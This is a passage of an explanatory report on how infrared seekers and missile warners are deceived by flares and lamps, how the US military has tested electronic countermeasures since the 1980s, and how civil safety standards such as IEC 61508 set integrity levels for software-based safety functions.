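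Narrowing the field of view also lets a seeker measure the aircraft and flare separately instead of averaging them. Some seekers do this by sweeping a small patch of view over the scene in a rosette or cross pattern, which relies on the aircraft and flare being far enough apart. Flare designers and pilots respond by releasing several different decoys together and in succession, so the seeker has more sources to distinguish. The geometry changes as the missile approaches, and White notes that a combination that fails at 10,000 feet may save the aircraft at 2,000.

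An imaging seeker uses an array of detectors to measure a target's shape and size. Suppose an array of 128 by 128 detectors covers a field of view three degrees wide. At 1 kilometre, an aircraft 15 metres long spans about 37 detectors, and a processor can distinguish it from a compact flare. At 20 kilometres it spans about two, so its shape is of little use. White expected imaging missiles to be the hardest to defeat and thought that aircraft might need decoys and jammers together.

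Crews could choose among these responses more easily if they knew which missile was coming. But a heat-seeking missile does not transmit, and in 2012 no fielded system could identify its type, so aircraft carry a mixture of flares. White is confident that engineers can always design a decoy for a missile they understand, but many designs are in service, and crews may meet one that nobody on their side has examined.

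### The AIM-9P and the Soviet flares

Missile designers had the same problem with flares they had not examined. The AIM-9P, a later Sidewinder, could reject flares, but American engineers had developed that ability against American flares.

John Manclark learned what this meant while testing Soviet equipment as commander of the 4477th Test and Evaluation Squadron, a secret American unit that flew Soviet MiGs in Nevada. *Personal account of USAF Cold War MiG squadron* (Palmer, 2012) reproduces part of his story from an article by the journalist Bill Sweetman. By Manclark's account, the CIA supplied a flare dispenser from a Soviet Su-25 attack jet that had come down in Afghanistan. It arrived as a box with wires hanging out, and the squadron's mechanics had it working on a MiG-21 within four hours.

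In tests in 1987, the AIM-9P tracked its target despite American flares, but Soviet flares decoyed it. Manclark said the Soviet flares "were dirty, and none of them looked the same". They differed from American flares in burn time, intensity and the way they separated from the aircraft. He described similar trouble with American simulators of Soviet surface-to-air missile systems, which differed from the real equipment every time the Americans obtained it. He chose the AIM-9P as his example because it had left service, and said that much the same had happened with weapons he could not discuss.

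This is one man's recollection 25 years later, with no count of trials. His official U.S. Air Force biography, *John T. Manclark*, says he retired as a colonel in 1994 and later oversaw the service's testing and its acquisition of foreign equipment. He was well placed to know, although the story also supports buying and testing enemy equipment, which was his job. His account is physically plausible. For instance, a missile that rejects any source reaching full brightness within a quarter of a second would not reject a badly made flare that takes half a second.

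More tests against American flares would not have revealed the fault. If the missile had rejected 100 out of 100, that would have shown with 95 per cent confidence that it rejected more than 97 per cent of such flares, but it would not have given a rejection rate for Soviet ones. The missile had the same weakness as the Navy's early jammer fixes, which Hyatt criticised for countering only specific forms of jamming. A learned detector trained on the same American flares could fail in the same way, however many examples it had.

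According to White, the American Stinger missile, introduced in Afghanistan in 1986, led Soviet designers to speed up their work on flares. The older SA-7b had no defence against flares, but the Stinger caused heavy losses and forced Soviet aircraft to fly high or at night. Nothing suggests that the designers had studied the AIM-9P, so that missile failed against flares that merely happened to be different. An opponent who knew its rejection rule could have designed flares to get past it, so even a test with captured flares may overstate how well a missile will do against later ones.

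The Foreign Technology Division's *Have Cargo Captive Flight Tests* (1974), a report once classified secret, belongs to an earlier programme in which American testers examined foreign equipment in flight. In a captive test, an aircraft or ground van carries a working seeker that stays on its mounting. The seeker views a real aircraft and real flares, but the distance does not shrink as it would in an attack. White also wants testers to establish why a seeker followed or ignored a flare. If it kept following the aircraft because the flare was too dim, the test provides little evidence of its ability to reject a brighter one.

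A test of an infrared jammer shows the same problem from the aircraft's side. The jammer, a pulsing heat source that stays on the aircraft, misleads the seeker about direction, much as a pulsing radio jammer misleads a conical-scan radar. In the early 1970s, testers fired 17 American Redeye missiles at a drone with its jammer on, and all of them missed. They fired an 18th with the jammer off, and it hit. Seventeen misses in 17 shots give 95 per cent confidence that the jammer would defeat more than 83 per cent of Redeyes under those conditions. But the wide misses came from an overloaded stage in the electronics that only the Redeye had, and the Redeye worked at a short wavelength where jamming was easier. Later missiles of the same general type missed less often and by smaller distances.

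Simulated threats that do not accurately represent real ones have remained a problem since the Cold War. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Accelerate Weapons Testing Or … Fail?* (2023) describes a Pentagon test report that includes them among the difficulties.

### How an aircraft warner recognises a missile

A crew can do without a warning by releasing flares continuously in a dangerous area. White calls this highly effective, but it takes a very large number of flares. A missile warner saves flares by releasing them only when a missile is approaching. Modern laser jammers depend on a warner even more, because their narrow beams have to hit the missile's optics.

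Ultraviolet warners use the solar-blind region, a waveband in which ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs nearly all sunlight. A sensor at low altitude can therefore detect a burning rocket motor against almost no natural background. Their range is fairly short because air scatters ultraviolet strongly, and ozone over cities shortens it further. The method does not suit high-flying aircraft, which have less ozone above them, or aircraft with afterburners, which emit ultraviolet themselves.

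Infrared warners can detect missiles farther away. They may also detect the missile's hot body after its motor has burned out, which matters against air-to-air missiles, whose motors may stop miles from the target. But they also pick up many more harmless sources, including sunlit surfaces, chimneys and fires. Comparing several infrared bands helps distinguish missiles from these sources, because hot carbon dioxide in a rocket's exhaust emits strongly at particular wavelengths, while sunlight reflected from a roof has a different spectrum.

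Both types also measure how the source changes. A missile on course to hit stays at nearly the same bearing from the aircraft, while most of the background drifts past. It also brightens rapidly. If the motor burns steadily and the missile closes at constant speed, its brightness E at the sensor is proportional to 1/t², where t is the time left before impact. Differentiating gives

t = 2E / (dE/dt).

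The processor can estimate the time left from how quickly the source brightens, without knowing the missile's distance or the power of its motor. A missile five seconds away is brightening by 40 per cent a second. A fire directly ahead of a helicopter also stays at a constant bearing, but when it is 50 seconds away it is brightening by only 4 per cent a second. A gun's muzzle flash may be bright, but it disappears almost at once, so the processor can reject it by waiting to see whether the source persists.

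A warner that waits longer before declaring a missile uses up time the crew may not have. White reports that attackers in Iraq sometimes fired shoulder-launched missiles from within 1 kilometre. At an average speed of 500 metres a second, a missile covers 1 kilometre in two seconds, so an extra half-second of observation uses a quarter of the time. The flare must then ignite and draw the missile away. Declaring sooner leaves more time for this but causes more false alarms from flashes and fires. A dispenser that holds 60 flares and releases six at each alarm will be empty after ten false alarms.

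These checks were chosen to distinguish missiles from background sources that weren't designed to deceive the warner. An opponent can build a source that passes them, such as a lamp on the ground that brightens at the same rate as an approaching missile. Testers use ground-based missile simulators to trigger warners without firing anything at a crewed aircraft, and how useful their results are depends on how closely the simulator matches a real missile.

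### Fielded warners

Many American military helicopters and transport aircraft carry the AN/AAR-47 missile warner. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, judged a 2004 test of it on the KC-130J tanker inadequate because of the way testers had simulated missiles from the ground. The Navy repeated the test with better procedures and a new version of the sensor. DOT&E's *AN/AAR-47 A(V)2 Upgrade Missile / Laser Warning Receiver* says that the new version, which has an additional detector to reduce its sensitivity to bright light, was operationally effective on that aircraft.

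The same report says that every version of the AAR-47 has a substantial limitation in certain environments that may significantly degrade its ability to detect threats. The details are classified, and DOT&E urged the Navy and Air Force to make sure crews understood them. "Operationally effective" therefore means the warner was useful under the conditions of the assessment, and an outsider cannot tell how often crews would encounter those environments.

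In October 2004, testers at White Sands in New Mexico fired live missiles past the sensors of the Army's AN/AAR-57, or Common Missile Warning System, to measure whether it detected them and cued flares in time. Live firings at a desert range can show whether a warner detects missiles, but they reveal little about how it responds to a city at war. The Army then fitted the system to about 68 aircraft for operations in the Middle East and Central Asia. DOT&E's *Advanced Threat Infrared Countermeasures/Common Missile Warning System (ATIRCM/CMWS)* records that the Army stopped using it because of its high false-alarm rate, then allowed crews to use it again after more training while engineers worked on the software.

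The Army also adopted software tailored to current operations, which covered a shorter list of threats. This made sense if intelligence officers knew which missiles the local fighters had, but it made the warner's performance depend on their judgement. The list could become out of date if an opponent acquired a different missile.

By 2010, the AAR-57 was on 1,097 aircraft. DOT&E's *ATIRCM QRC/CMWS* gives its reliability in service as 1,155 hours, nearly three times the required 423. The same assessment reports that the system's effectiveness was limited because it lacked more advanced threat-detection algorithms, and that it had had no dedicated operational test since November 2005. The reliability figure measures how often the equipment breaks down, so it does not count missiles that a working warner misses because of its detection rule. None of these three reports publishes a detection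 probability or a false-alarm rate.

DOT&E also found a problem in tests of the laser jammer that worked with the AAR-57 on Chinook helicopters. A laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida had connected the laser in a way that did not match how it operated on the aircraft. The Army corrected this only after analysts had compared the laboratory setup with the aircraft.

The Army continues to change the AAR-57's detection rules. Mobility Engineering's *Researchers Create New Test Station for Missile Warning System* describes how engineers use simulated flight conditions to test periodic software updates for more than 1,000 units before release. Each update can add detection of newly discovered threats, but it may also change how the warner responds to scenes that earlier versions handled correctly.

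Newer sensors collect much more information, but false alarms remain a problem. The F-35 fighter has six cameras that together cover every direction and provide missile warning. POGO, a watchdog group that has long criticised the aircraft, reports in *F-35 Continues to Stumble* that false targets, unstable images and too much information led pilots to switch off some inputs. White had expected larger detector arrays and faster processors to improve warning, but doubted they would be enough against air-to-air missiles and suggested combining infrared warners with radar.

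The war in Ukraine has produced many more aircraft losses but little public evidence about missile warners. Both sides have lost helicopters and attack jets to shoulder-launched missiles since 2022, and some of the older aircraft carry no warner. Film of a helicopter being hit usually cannot show whether a warner missed the missile, warned of it too late or released flares that failed to decoy it. The armed forces whose recordings could distinguish these failures have good reason to keep those recordings secret.

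## 1975–2026: How deception entered military requirements and tests

The Applied Physics Laboratory designed for an informed opponent because its engineers had seen the alternative fail. But an army buys equipment from many contractors, and most of the managers in charge are not experts on jamming or decoys. By 1980 the US Army expected these managers to consider countermeasures, but its instructions were scattered across regulations, letters and pamphlets, so it hired a contractor to gather them into one volume. The *Handbook for the Integration of Countermeasure/Counter-Countermeasure Considerations* (Murray, Bobbitt and Carman, 1980) describes who should ask how an enemy might defeat a new system, when to ask, and what to do with the answer.

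### Who acts, and when

Three groups shared the work. Combat developers wrote the requirements on behalf of the soldiers who would use the equipment. Materiel developers were the engineers and laboratories that designed it. Intelligence analysts estimated what the enemy could do. All three groups had tasks to finish before each milestone, a formal review where senior officials decided whether a programme could continue.

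| Stage | Combat developers | Materiel developers | Intelligence analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme starts | Identify weaknesses in current equipment | Develop new ECCM technology | Project the enemy's countermeasures in general terms |
| Choosing a concept | Compare technical remedies with changes in tactics | Model each concept under countermeasures | Rank the enemy's likely responses to the new system |
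| Prototypes | Set the minimum ECCM the system must have | Test whether the proposed ECCM works | Work out the threat to the prototype's particular features |
| Full engineering | Test in the most realistic countermeasures they can arrange | Measure the weaknesses that remain | Update the likely responses |
| In service | Look for new weaknesses as tactics change | Design improvements | Report changes in the enemy's abilities |

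Engineers also had to check every other design change for its effect on these weaknesses. A programme was not supposed to enter production on a promise to correct serious faults later unless tests supported the promise.

Once the Army had approved the final requirement, however, a newly discovered countermeasure would not normally delay production unless it badly impaired a unit's ability to do its job. Engineers would deal with it later as a product improvement. Some cut-off is unavoidable, because equipment would never reach the troops if its design kept changing. But a cut-off allows the kind of late fix, built around existing equipment, that had worked so badly for the Navy's missile designers in the 1950s.

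### Susceptibility and vulnerability

To begin the analysis, a group of users, engineers and intelligence analysts divided the system into parts that differed in location, function or weakness, then listed the countermeasures an enemy might use against each. For Copperhead, an artillery shell that homes on a laser spot, the group found seven parts, including the shell itself, the soldier's laser, a drone that carried another laser, the guns and the radio links.

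The same exercise for an aircraft's missile warner might list the optics, the detection rule, the connection to the flare dispenser and the crew. An enemy could dazzle the optics, fool the detection rule with a lamp that brightens like a missile, or cause false alarms until the dispenser is empty or the crew switches the warner off. Only the lamp attack requires the detector to mistake one thing for another in a way that a laboratory test of the detection rule would reveal.

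Murray and colleagues then distinguish susceptibility from vulnerability, two terms that people often use interchangeably. Susceptibility is the degree to which a weakness leaves a system open to effective attack. Vulnerability means that the system suffers a definite loss of performance when an enemy subjects it to a certain level of attack. A missile-warning detector that classifies a brightening lamp as a missile is susceptible to lamps. It is also vulnerable if an enemy can put a suitable lamp where the aircraft flies and the resulting false alarms stop the aircraft from doing its job.

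This distinction saves money, because engineers can leave a weakness alone if nobody is able to exploit it. But judging that requires good intelligence about the adversary. Murray and colleagues saw little point in calculating how a drone's data link would stand up to sophisticated, computer-controlled deception if the projected threat did not include it, and they worried that the calculation would distract from more realistic threats. An analyst who followed this advice for the AIM-9P missile would have had no reason to study flares that burned differently from American ones. The handbook does at least require the group to record why it left a countermeasure out, so later reviewers can reopen the question.

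Laboratories next calculated how each part would perform against each countermeasure, one pair at a time. They gave the results as ranges because neither the threat nor the design was fully known. A second analysis put the whole system into a simulated battle, where countermeasures could combine. For instance, enemy air defences might force a drone to fly lower or farther away, which could lengthen its radio link and make it easier to jam, even if the drone could have coped with either threat alone. The missile in Hyatt's example likewise failed against jamming and weaving together.

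Computer models of the time could not handle such combinations, so the group talked through the mission, stopping at each significant event while a computer calculated ranges or hit probabilities. Murray and colleagues thought this might give people more insight than a fully automatic simulation. At the end, decision makers received a list of possible remedies with the cost and effectiveness of each. Some were cheap. For example, moving a drone's launch site 5 kilometres farther back might make it much harder to find without affecting the drone's mission.

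### Ranked reactions

The "reactive threat" entered the procedure through the analysts' ranked list of enemy responses. The list had to cover what the enemy would probably do because the new system existed, throughout the system's service life. Engineers told the analysts which features of the design an enemy could detect or exploit. The results went into the requirement, the study of costs and effectiveness, and the test plans.

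This is close to the responsive-threat doctrine behind Talos, but it differs in who looks for the weakness. In the Talos trials, people who knew the design spent years attacking the real seeker. The Army's procedure relied mainly on analysts to predict an attack and on engineers to calculate its effect. A weakness that neither group imagined would be missing from the list and from any test based on it.

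Murray and colleagues write in the handbook that programmes had "all too frequently" done the countermeasure analysis only partially or left it until late in development. Managers then had to choose between delaying the system and fielding one that an enemy could easily counter.

Engineers and analysts also blamed each other. Engineers wanted complete technical details of the threat early, projected over the system's lifetime. Analysts answered that early designs were too vague to have a specific threat, that engineers later changed those designs drastically, and that the engineers' questions were imprecise. The analysts thought they could project an enemy's tactics and organisation fairly reliably, but found its technology much harder to project. Both complaints are reasonable, because nobody can predict the counter to a design that does not exist yet, and a firm design is expensive to change.

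Murray and colleagues proposed giving analysts the Army's long-range studies so that they could start work before a programme existed. The analysts would have had more time, but they still would not have known what an enemy would invent.

### A Navy handbook and a manual for all the services

The Navy issued its own guidance, *MIL-HDBK-293, Military Handbook*, on 5 June 1987. The handbook's entry in EverySpec, an online library of military standards, lists the intended readers as project directors, intelligence staff and the people who design and build naval radars. EverySpec still marks the handbook as active.

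Its introduction is written for a reader whose background is mainly in management. According to the introduction, even if engineers could build a radar that no countermeasure affected, an enemy would eventually discover how its ECCM worked, or would find a way to overpower or evade it. The introduction describes the contest as never stable, and says that forecasting how well an ECCM technique will work and finding a reliable long-term solution are both difficult and sometimes impossible to do in time. The project director has to gather the available information from secret sources that may be incomplete or hard to reach.

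If no solution lasts, a favourable test result is valid only for a limited time. An unchanged radar that passed in 1987 might fail in 1992 because the opponent had changed. Engineers can estimate how quickly wear will make a part's test result out of date, but an ECCM result becomes out of date when an opponent learns enough to respond, and the owner may not find out when that happens.

The Defense Department's acquisition manual of February 1991, DoD 5000.2-M, required threat assessments for major programmes in all the services to consider the reactive threat, meaning how an enemy might respond to the new system, as well as the enemy's existing forces. Eaton had argued for this idea in one laboratory, and it now had a heading in a standard document. The heading ensured that assessments would address the subject, but their writers might still not think like an attacker.

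### How much a technique is worth

A requirement is easier to enforce if it contains a number. For jamming, engineers have one called the ECCM improvement factor, which the radar engineer Stephen Johnston proposed in 1974. It compares the jamming power an opponent needs before and after the designer adds a technique:

improvement factor = jamming power needed with the technique / jamming power needed without it,

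where both amounts of power leave the radar with the same ratio of signal to jamming at its output.

Suppose a radar stays on one frequency and accepts a band 1 megahertz wide. A jammer that concentrates 10 watts of noise in that band is just strong enough to hide an aircraft. The designer makes the radar hop at random across 200 megahertz. If the jammer spreads its noise across that whole range, only a two-hundredth of the noise enters the receiver, so the jammer needs 2,000 watts to hide the same aircraft. The improvement factor is 200, or 23 decibels.

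Factors multiply if the techniques work independently. Suppose the jamming enters through a sidelobe and a canceller removes 90 per cent of its amplitude. A hundredth of its power remains, so the canceller's factor is 100, and the two techniques together have a factor of 20,000. The opponent would now need 200 kilowatts.

These numbers depend on both the technique and the jammer. If the opponent had already been spreading noise across all 200 megahertz, frequency hopping would gain nothing, and its factor would be 1. The canceller's factor also falls to 1 if the jammer moves into the main beam. A quoted factor of 20,000 therefore means little unless the manufacturer also describes the jammer.

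The measure works even less well for deception. Extra power does not help a repeater against leading-edge tracking, so the factor is effectively infinite until the opponent learns to predict the next pulse. After that, the technique gives no protection by itself. The opponent needs information about the radar's timing, which the formula does not include. The same problem applies to a missile warner, since the main difficulty in fooling one may be finding out what it classifies as a missile.

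### From a computer model to the open air

In 1993, after Congress demanded a standard process for testing electronic warfare equipment, the Pentagon convened a task force to develop one. The Department of Defense's *A Description of the DoD Test and Evaluation Process* (1994) describes the resulting process, which took effect immediately for all electronic warfare programmes under the Pentagon's test oversight. The document classifies missile-warning systems as a form of electronic protection, so the process covers them.

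The process has five steps, which testers repeat as a programme advances. They first find out what the decision maker needs to know. They then predict the results and work out how much data they need. Next they run the tests, compare the measurements with the predictions, and write an assessment. Finally, the decision maker weighs the assessment against cost, urgency and other factors.

The prediction is the most useful part of this for judging a sensor. If a warner detects more or fewer missiles than the model predicted, the engineers have misunderstood either the warner or the conditions. A result that is better than predicted may depend on a peculiarity of the test. A tester who records only whether the warner passed would miss the discrepancy.

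Testing proceeds in stages. Engineers start with digital models, which they can run many times but which contain only what their developers put in. They then measure individual components and connect them in a laboratory. Hardware-in-the-loop tests follow, as in the Talos trials. The threat simulator in these tests can be open-loop, following a script whatever the equipment does, or closed-loop, reacting as a missile would if it turned after a decoy. These tests take place indoors, where outsiders cannot observe them and engineers can repeat them under identical conditions, possibly years before the aircraft is available.

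Testers later install the complete equipment on its aircraft and may place the aircraft in an anechoic chamber, whose walls absorb radio waves so that echoes do not distort the measurements. There they can find out whether the aircraft's own transmitters interfere with the equipment. The final stage is the open-air range, where the equipment is exposed to real weather, terrain and movement, but testers can run relatively few trials.

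According to the Department of Defense, the data and simulated threats become more faithful as a programme advances, and costs rise rapidly. Early decisions therefore rest on the least faithful imitations of the enemy. If the digital model and the laboratory simulator both draw on the same mistaken intelligence about a flare or a jammer, their results will agree, but that agreement will not be evidence about the real device. An open-air test against American equipment built from the same intelligence would repeat the mistake and cost more.

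The process also encourages testers to search old records first and to skip tests if a new system is similar enough to an earlier one. This is sensible for vibration or power consumption but riskier for deception, because opponents have had more time to study the earlier system since it was tested.

### A sample missile warner

To show how requirements should lead to tests, the task force included a sample set for a missile warner. The figures below come from a revised edition, the Department of Defense's *A Description of the DoD Test and Evaluation Process* (1996):

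| Requirement | Objective |
|---|---|
| Probability that the aircraft survives an offensive mission | 0.98 |
| Probability of detecting an incoming missile | 0.99 |
| Probability of triggering a countermeasure or manoeuvre | 0.99 |
| Detection range | 10 nautical miles |
| False-alarm rate | To be determined |
| Accuracy of the missile's direction | 10 degrees |
| Estimate of time to impact | To be determined |
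| Missile types to tell apart | Top 10 |
| Missiles handled at once | 5 |

These are illustrations, not the specification of a real warner, but they show what the task force considered a good set of requirements. If the survival figure refers to a single missile attack, every flare response would have to succeed, because a warner that detects 99 per cent of missiles and triggers a response to 99 per cent of those responds to only 98 per cent of all missiles.

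The detection figure is also hard to prove. Testers would need about 300 firings without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that the warner detects at least 99 per cent of missiles. They would need about 3,000 to show this separately for each of ten missile types. No programme fires that many live missiles past its sensors, so most of the evidence has to come from models and simulators.

A detection probability also means little while the false-alarm rate is "to be determined", because a warner that declared a missile every second would detect them all. Both figures depend on the detection threshold that engineers choose, yet the programme in the sample sets a limit on false alarms only at its second milestone and refines it at the third.

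The sample has no row for decoys, lamps or any other attempt to deceive the warner. A programme could add one, and the survival requirement would cover deception indirectly if the test mission included it. But under the sample as written, a warner could meet every detection requirement and still mistake a well-made imitation for a missile.

### Rules for today's sensors and for AI

The Army's handbook called for a System Threat Assessment Report on each major system, and such reports remained standard until the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat report replaced them in the later 2010s. Analysts assemble the newer report partly from shared modules on particular kinds of threat, which they can update without rewriting the whole report. Programmes also name critical intelligence parameters, enemy capabilities that would seriously harm the system if they passed a stated threshold. If analysts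 learn that an enemy has crossed a threshold, they alert the programme. This shortens the delay between a new threat and a response, provided that the programme named the right parameter and intelligence agencies can observe it.

In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a set of manuals on operational testing. One covers electromagnetic attack along with missiles, cyber attack and other dangers that a system must survive. Another, DoDM 5000.101, covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

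The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, comes closer to the language of ECCM. It requires tests to show that such weapons function as expected against adaptive adversaries who take realistic and practicable countermeasures. It also requires regression tests, which repeat earlier tests after a software change to check that nothing has got worse. The directive would apply to a warning sensor only as part of a larger weapon system, since the sensor is not itself a weapon. But both requirements would suit a learned detector. Retraining can change its response to any scene, including scenes absent from the new data.

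"Realistic and practicable" does not specify how much the test adversary may know. One tester could reasonably assume that the enemy has seen the aircraft fly but has never obtained the detector, while another could assume that the enemy has captured one and can record its response to thousands of images. The same detector might pass the first test and fail the second. The Talos engineers assumed an adversary with full knowledge, and a programme that assumes less should explain why.

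### The test office since 2025

These rules depend on people who can tell a programme that its test was inadequate. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 because, according to CBS News, lawmakers were concerned that the Pentagon lacked an independent view of how weapons performed in realistic conditions.

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). He argued in the order that redundant and non-essential functions were slowing the delivery of weapons to the troops (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025).

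Figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts at the office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The space and strategic warfare group went from 14 posts to 3, then back up to 9, and the air warfare group from 14 to 4, then 6. Over roughly the same period, the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173, though staff cuts were only one of several reasons.

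GAO acknowledges that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but it also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. A letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), quotes further findings. The order ended the office's support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which managed its raw test data, and staff went without access to the central store of data for about two months. They also had trouble finding secure rooms for classified work. (The letter gives the earlier number of civilian posts as 126, which does not match GAO's table.)

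The office does not oversee many newer programmes. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to service. A learned detector that reached aircraft by this route might never undergo an independent operational test.

By 31 July 2026, DOT&E had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the letter. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes Congress's demand for an explanation. DOT&E's public reports had disclosed the AAR-47's limitation in certain environments and the AAR-57's high false-alarm rate in service.

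There is a case for secrecy, because an opponent who reads that a warner fails in a certain kind of scene knows what to build. In 1981, Masters covered equipment then in use in a separate classified volume rather than in the Navy's test textbook. But classification can protect the details of a weakness without hiding its existence, as DOT&E did with the AAR-47. If such reports stop being published, outsiders can no longer tell a warner that passed a demanding test from one that nobody tested.

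Testers also still tend to join programmes late. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on the Pentagon's test policies, and the Pentagon agreed fully with seven. The 13 included involving testers when programmes plan how to acquire a system. Murray and colleagues had made much the same complaint about countermeasures 45 years earlier.

### What a passed test proves

A warner that passes a well-run test works against the threats the testers chose, to the extent that their simulators resembled the real threats. This evidence is valuable and often the best available. The Soviet flares that defeated the AIM-9P show how much the value of a test depends on that resemblance.

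Neither the Army's handbook nor the Pentagon's test process states a probability that a sensor will be deceived. The nearest thing is the Army's range of results for each part against each countermeasure. To turn such results into an overall probability, analysts would have to add up

P(deceived) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + …,

where each p is the chance that the opponent uses a particular countermeasure, and each q is the chance that it works. Tests can measure the q values. The p values are an opponent's decisions.

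Suppose three countermeasures deceive a warner 1 per cent, 2 per cent and 60 per cent of the time. If testers treat the three as equally likely, they will calculate an overall probability of deception of 21 per cent. An opponent who knows the results will always use the third, so the figure in war would be 60 per cent. If intelligence analysts had not known about the third, the testers would have reported 1.5 per cent.

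The worst result among the known countermeasures is therefore less misleading than the average, but it is only a lower limit on what an opponent might achieve. This is a good reason for the military documents to avoid a single probability, though without one a commander cannot compare this risk numerically with others. Civil safety engineers do set numerical targets, called safety integrity levels, for unintentional failures.

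## 1985–2026: What civil functional-safety standards assume about failure

Chemical plants once guarded against an overheating reactor with electromechanical relays, which cut off the inflow when a temperature switch tripped. Programmable controllers reached industry in the 1980s, and many engineers doubted they were fit for the same job. Lundteigen's university text *Functional Safety* (2026) lists their objections. Engineers could see how a relay circuit worked and check it, but a software fault might stay hidden for years until an unusual condition triggered it. Software was also easy to change, and any change might introduce a new fault.

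In 1985 the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical equipment, set up a group to see whether one standard could cover such controllers in every industry. The resulting standard, IEC 61508, came out in 1998. Its second edition, from 2010, is still current. Manufacturers use it directly, and committees have adapted it for process plants, machinery, nuclear power and other sectors.

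### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

The procedure begins by considering the equipment that could do harm as if it had no safety systems. For a reactor, specialists in its design, operation and maintenance work through how temperature, pressure or flow could go wrong, what might cause each deviation, and what harm might follow. They estimate how often each dangerous event would happen and compare the risk with what regulators, the company and the public will accept.

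If the risk is too high, engineers redesign the plant or add protection. A safety function is protection that brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular dangerous event threatens. In the reactor, a sensor might detect overheating, and a controller might then close the inlet valve and open a vent. The function's safety integrity level (SIL) specifies how dependable it has to be:

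| SIL | Probability of failing on demand (demands less than once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent demands, or continuous operation) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Suppose the reactor's ordinary controls let it overheat once in five years, an overheated reactor bursts unless something intervenes, and the owner and regulator accept one burst in 10,000 years. The protection may then fail at most once in 2,000 demands, a probability of 0.0005, which calls for SIL 3. If the plant also has a mechanical relief valve that fails one time in 100, the electronic function may fail one time in 20, and SIL 1 is enough. This saves a lot of money, but the calculation is correct only if whatever disables the electronics does not also disable the valve.

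A rate of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour is one failure in about 11,400 years of continuous operation. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition, sets 10⁻⁹ per hour and 10⁻⁵ per demand as the lowest figures a builder may claim for a single system. The drafters considered these the limit of what relatively complex equipment can currently achieve.

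A reactor can be shut down and vented to reach a safe state. A missile-warning detector has no safe state, because staying silent is dangerous if a missile is coming and a false alarm may also be dangerous. Engineers could still measure the two errors separately, using a probability per demand for missed missiles and an hourly rate for false warnings. The three major American false warnings since 1960 (Thule, 1979 and 1980) give a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which falls in the SIL 1 band.

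### Where the failure rates come from

The bands suit random hardware failures, because engineers can count them. Suppose that 1,000 copies of the reactor's protection system run for ten years and suffer ten dangerous failures, each of which stays hidden until somebody tests the system. The failure rate λ is then one in 1,000 years for each copy. If staff test each system once a year, a failure lies hidden for six months on average, so the system is out of action for half a year in every thousand. With a test interval of τ,

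probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ/2 = (0.001 × 1)/2 = 0.0005.

That just meets the target for the reactor without a relief valve. Testing twice a year would halve the figure, and so would a component that failed half as often.

Engineers could not establish the strictest failure rates by running complete systems. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a function fails dangerously less than once in 100 million hours, they would need about 300 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or 34,000 years for a single unit. They instead combine the failure records of individual components, many of which have been in service in large numbers.

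### Systematic failures and graded effort

Software fails when an input triggers a mistake somebody made earlier, not through wear, and it fails in the same way each time. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI in safety systems, repeats the IEC 61508 definition of a systematic failure as one with a definite cause, which engineers can eliminate only by changing the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or other relevant factors. According to the report, functional safety concentrated on random hardware failures until software took over more safety functions, and then turned towards systematic failures.

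IEC 61508 handles these failures by requiring more work at higher levels. For SIL 1, for example, the 2010 edition highly recommends tests that enter every routine of a program. At SIL 2 the tests should execute every statement, at SIL 3 they should also take every branch, and at SIL 4 they should show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Similar tables cover specification, design, programming languages and reviews. Lundteigen explains that this is why the standard needs levels as well as probabilities. An engineer can use a target probability of 0.0005 to determine how reliable the hardware must be, but not how to write or check the program.

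IEC acknowledges in the draft that nobody can, in general, quantify the probability of a systematic failure, but it still allows a builder who has met all the requirements to claim the target failure rate for the whole function. The requirements are based on industry experience and judgement. A SIL 3 certificate therefore combines a calculated failure rate for the hardware with a record of the work done on the software, which is not a measurement in the ordinary sense.

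Some of these measures, such as test coverage, fit a learned detector poorly. A neural network's program is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions, and one image may execute every line. Engineers could therefore reach 100 per cent coverage without learning how the network responds to a second image. The detector's behaviour depends on millions of fitted numbers, which coverage does not measure.

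### Aircraft and cars

Civil aviation has its own standards, which separate failure rates from software effort more fully. ARP4761A describes how to assess an aircraft's safety. Engineers list each function, ask what would happen if it failed, and grade the effect from none to catastrophic. Regulators expect catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which usually means fewer than one per billion flight hours. They also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

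The grade then determines the software's development assurance level, from A for catastrophic effects down to E for none. DO-178C, the software standard, has 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. It assigns no failure rate to software at any level. Safety analysts therefore estimate failure probabilities for an aircraft's pumps and processors but treat its software as acceptable once the developer has met the objectives.

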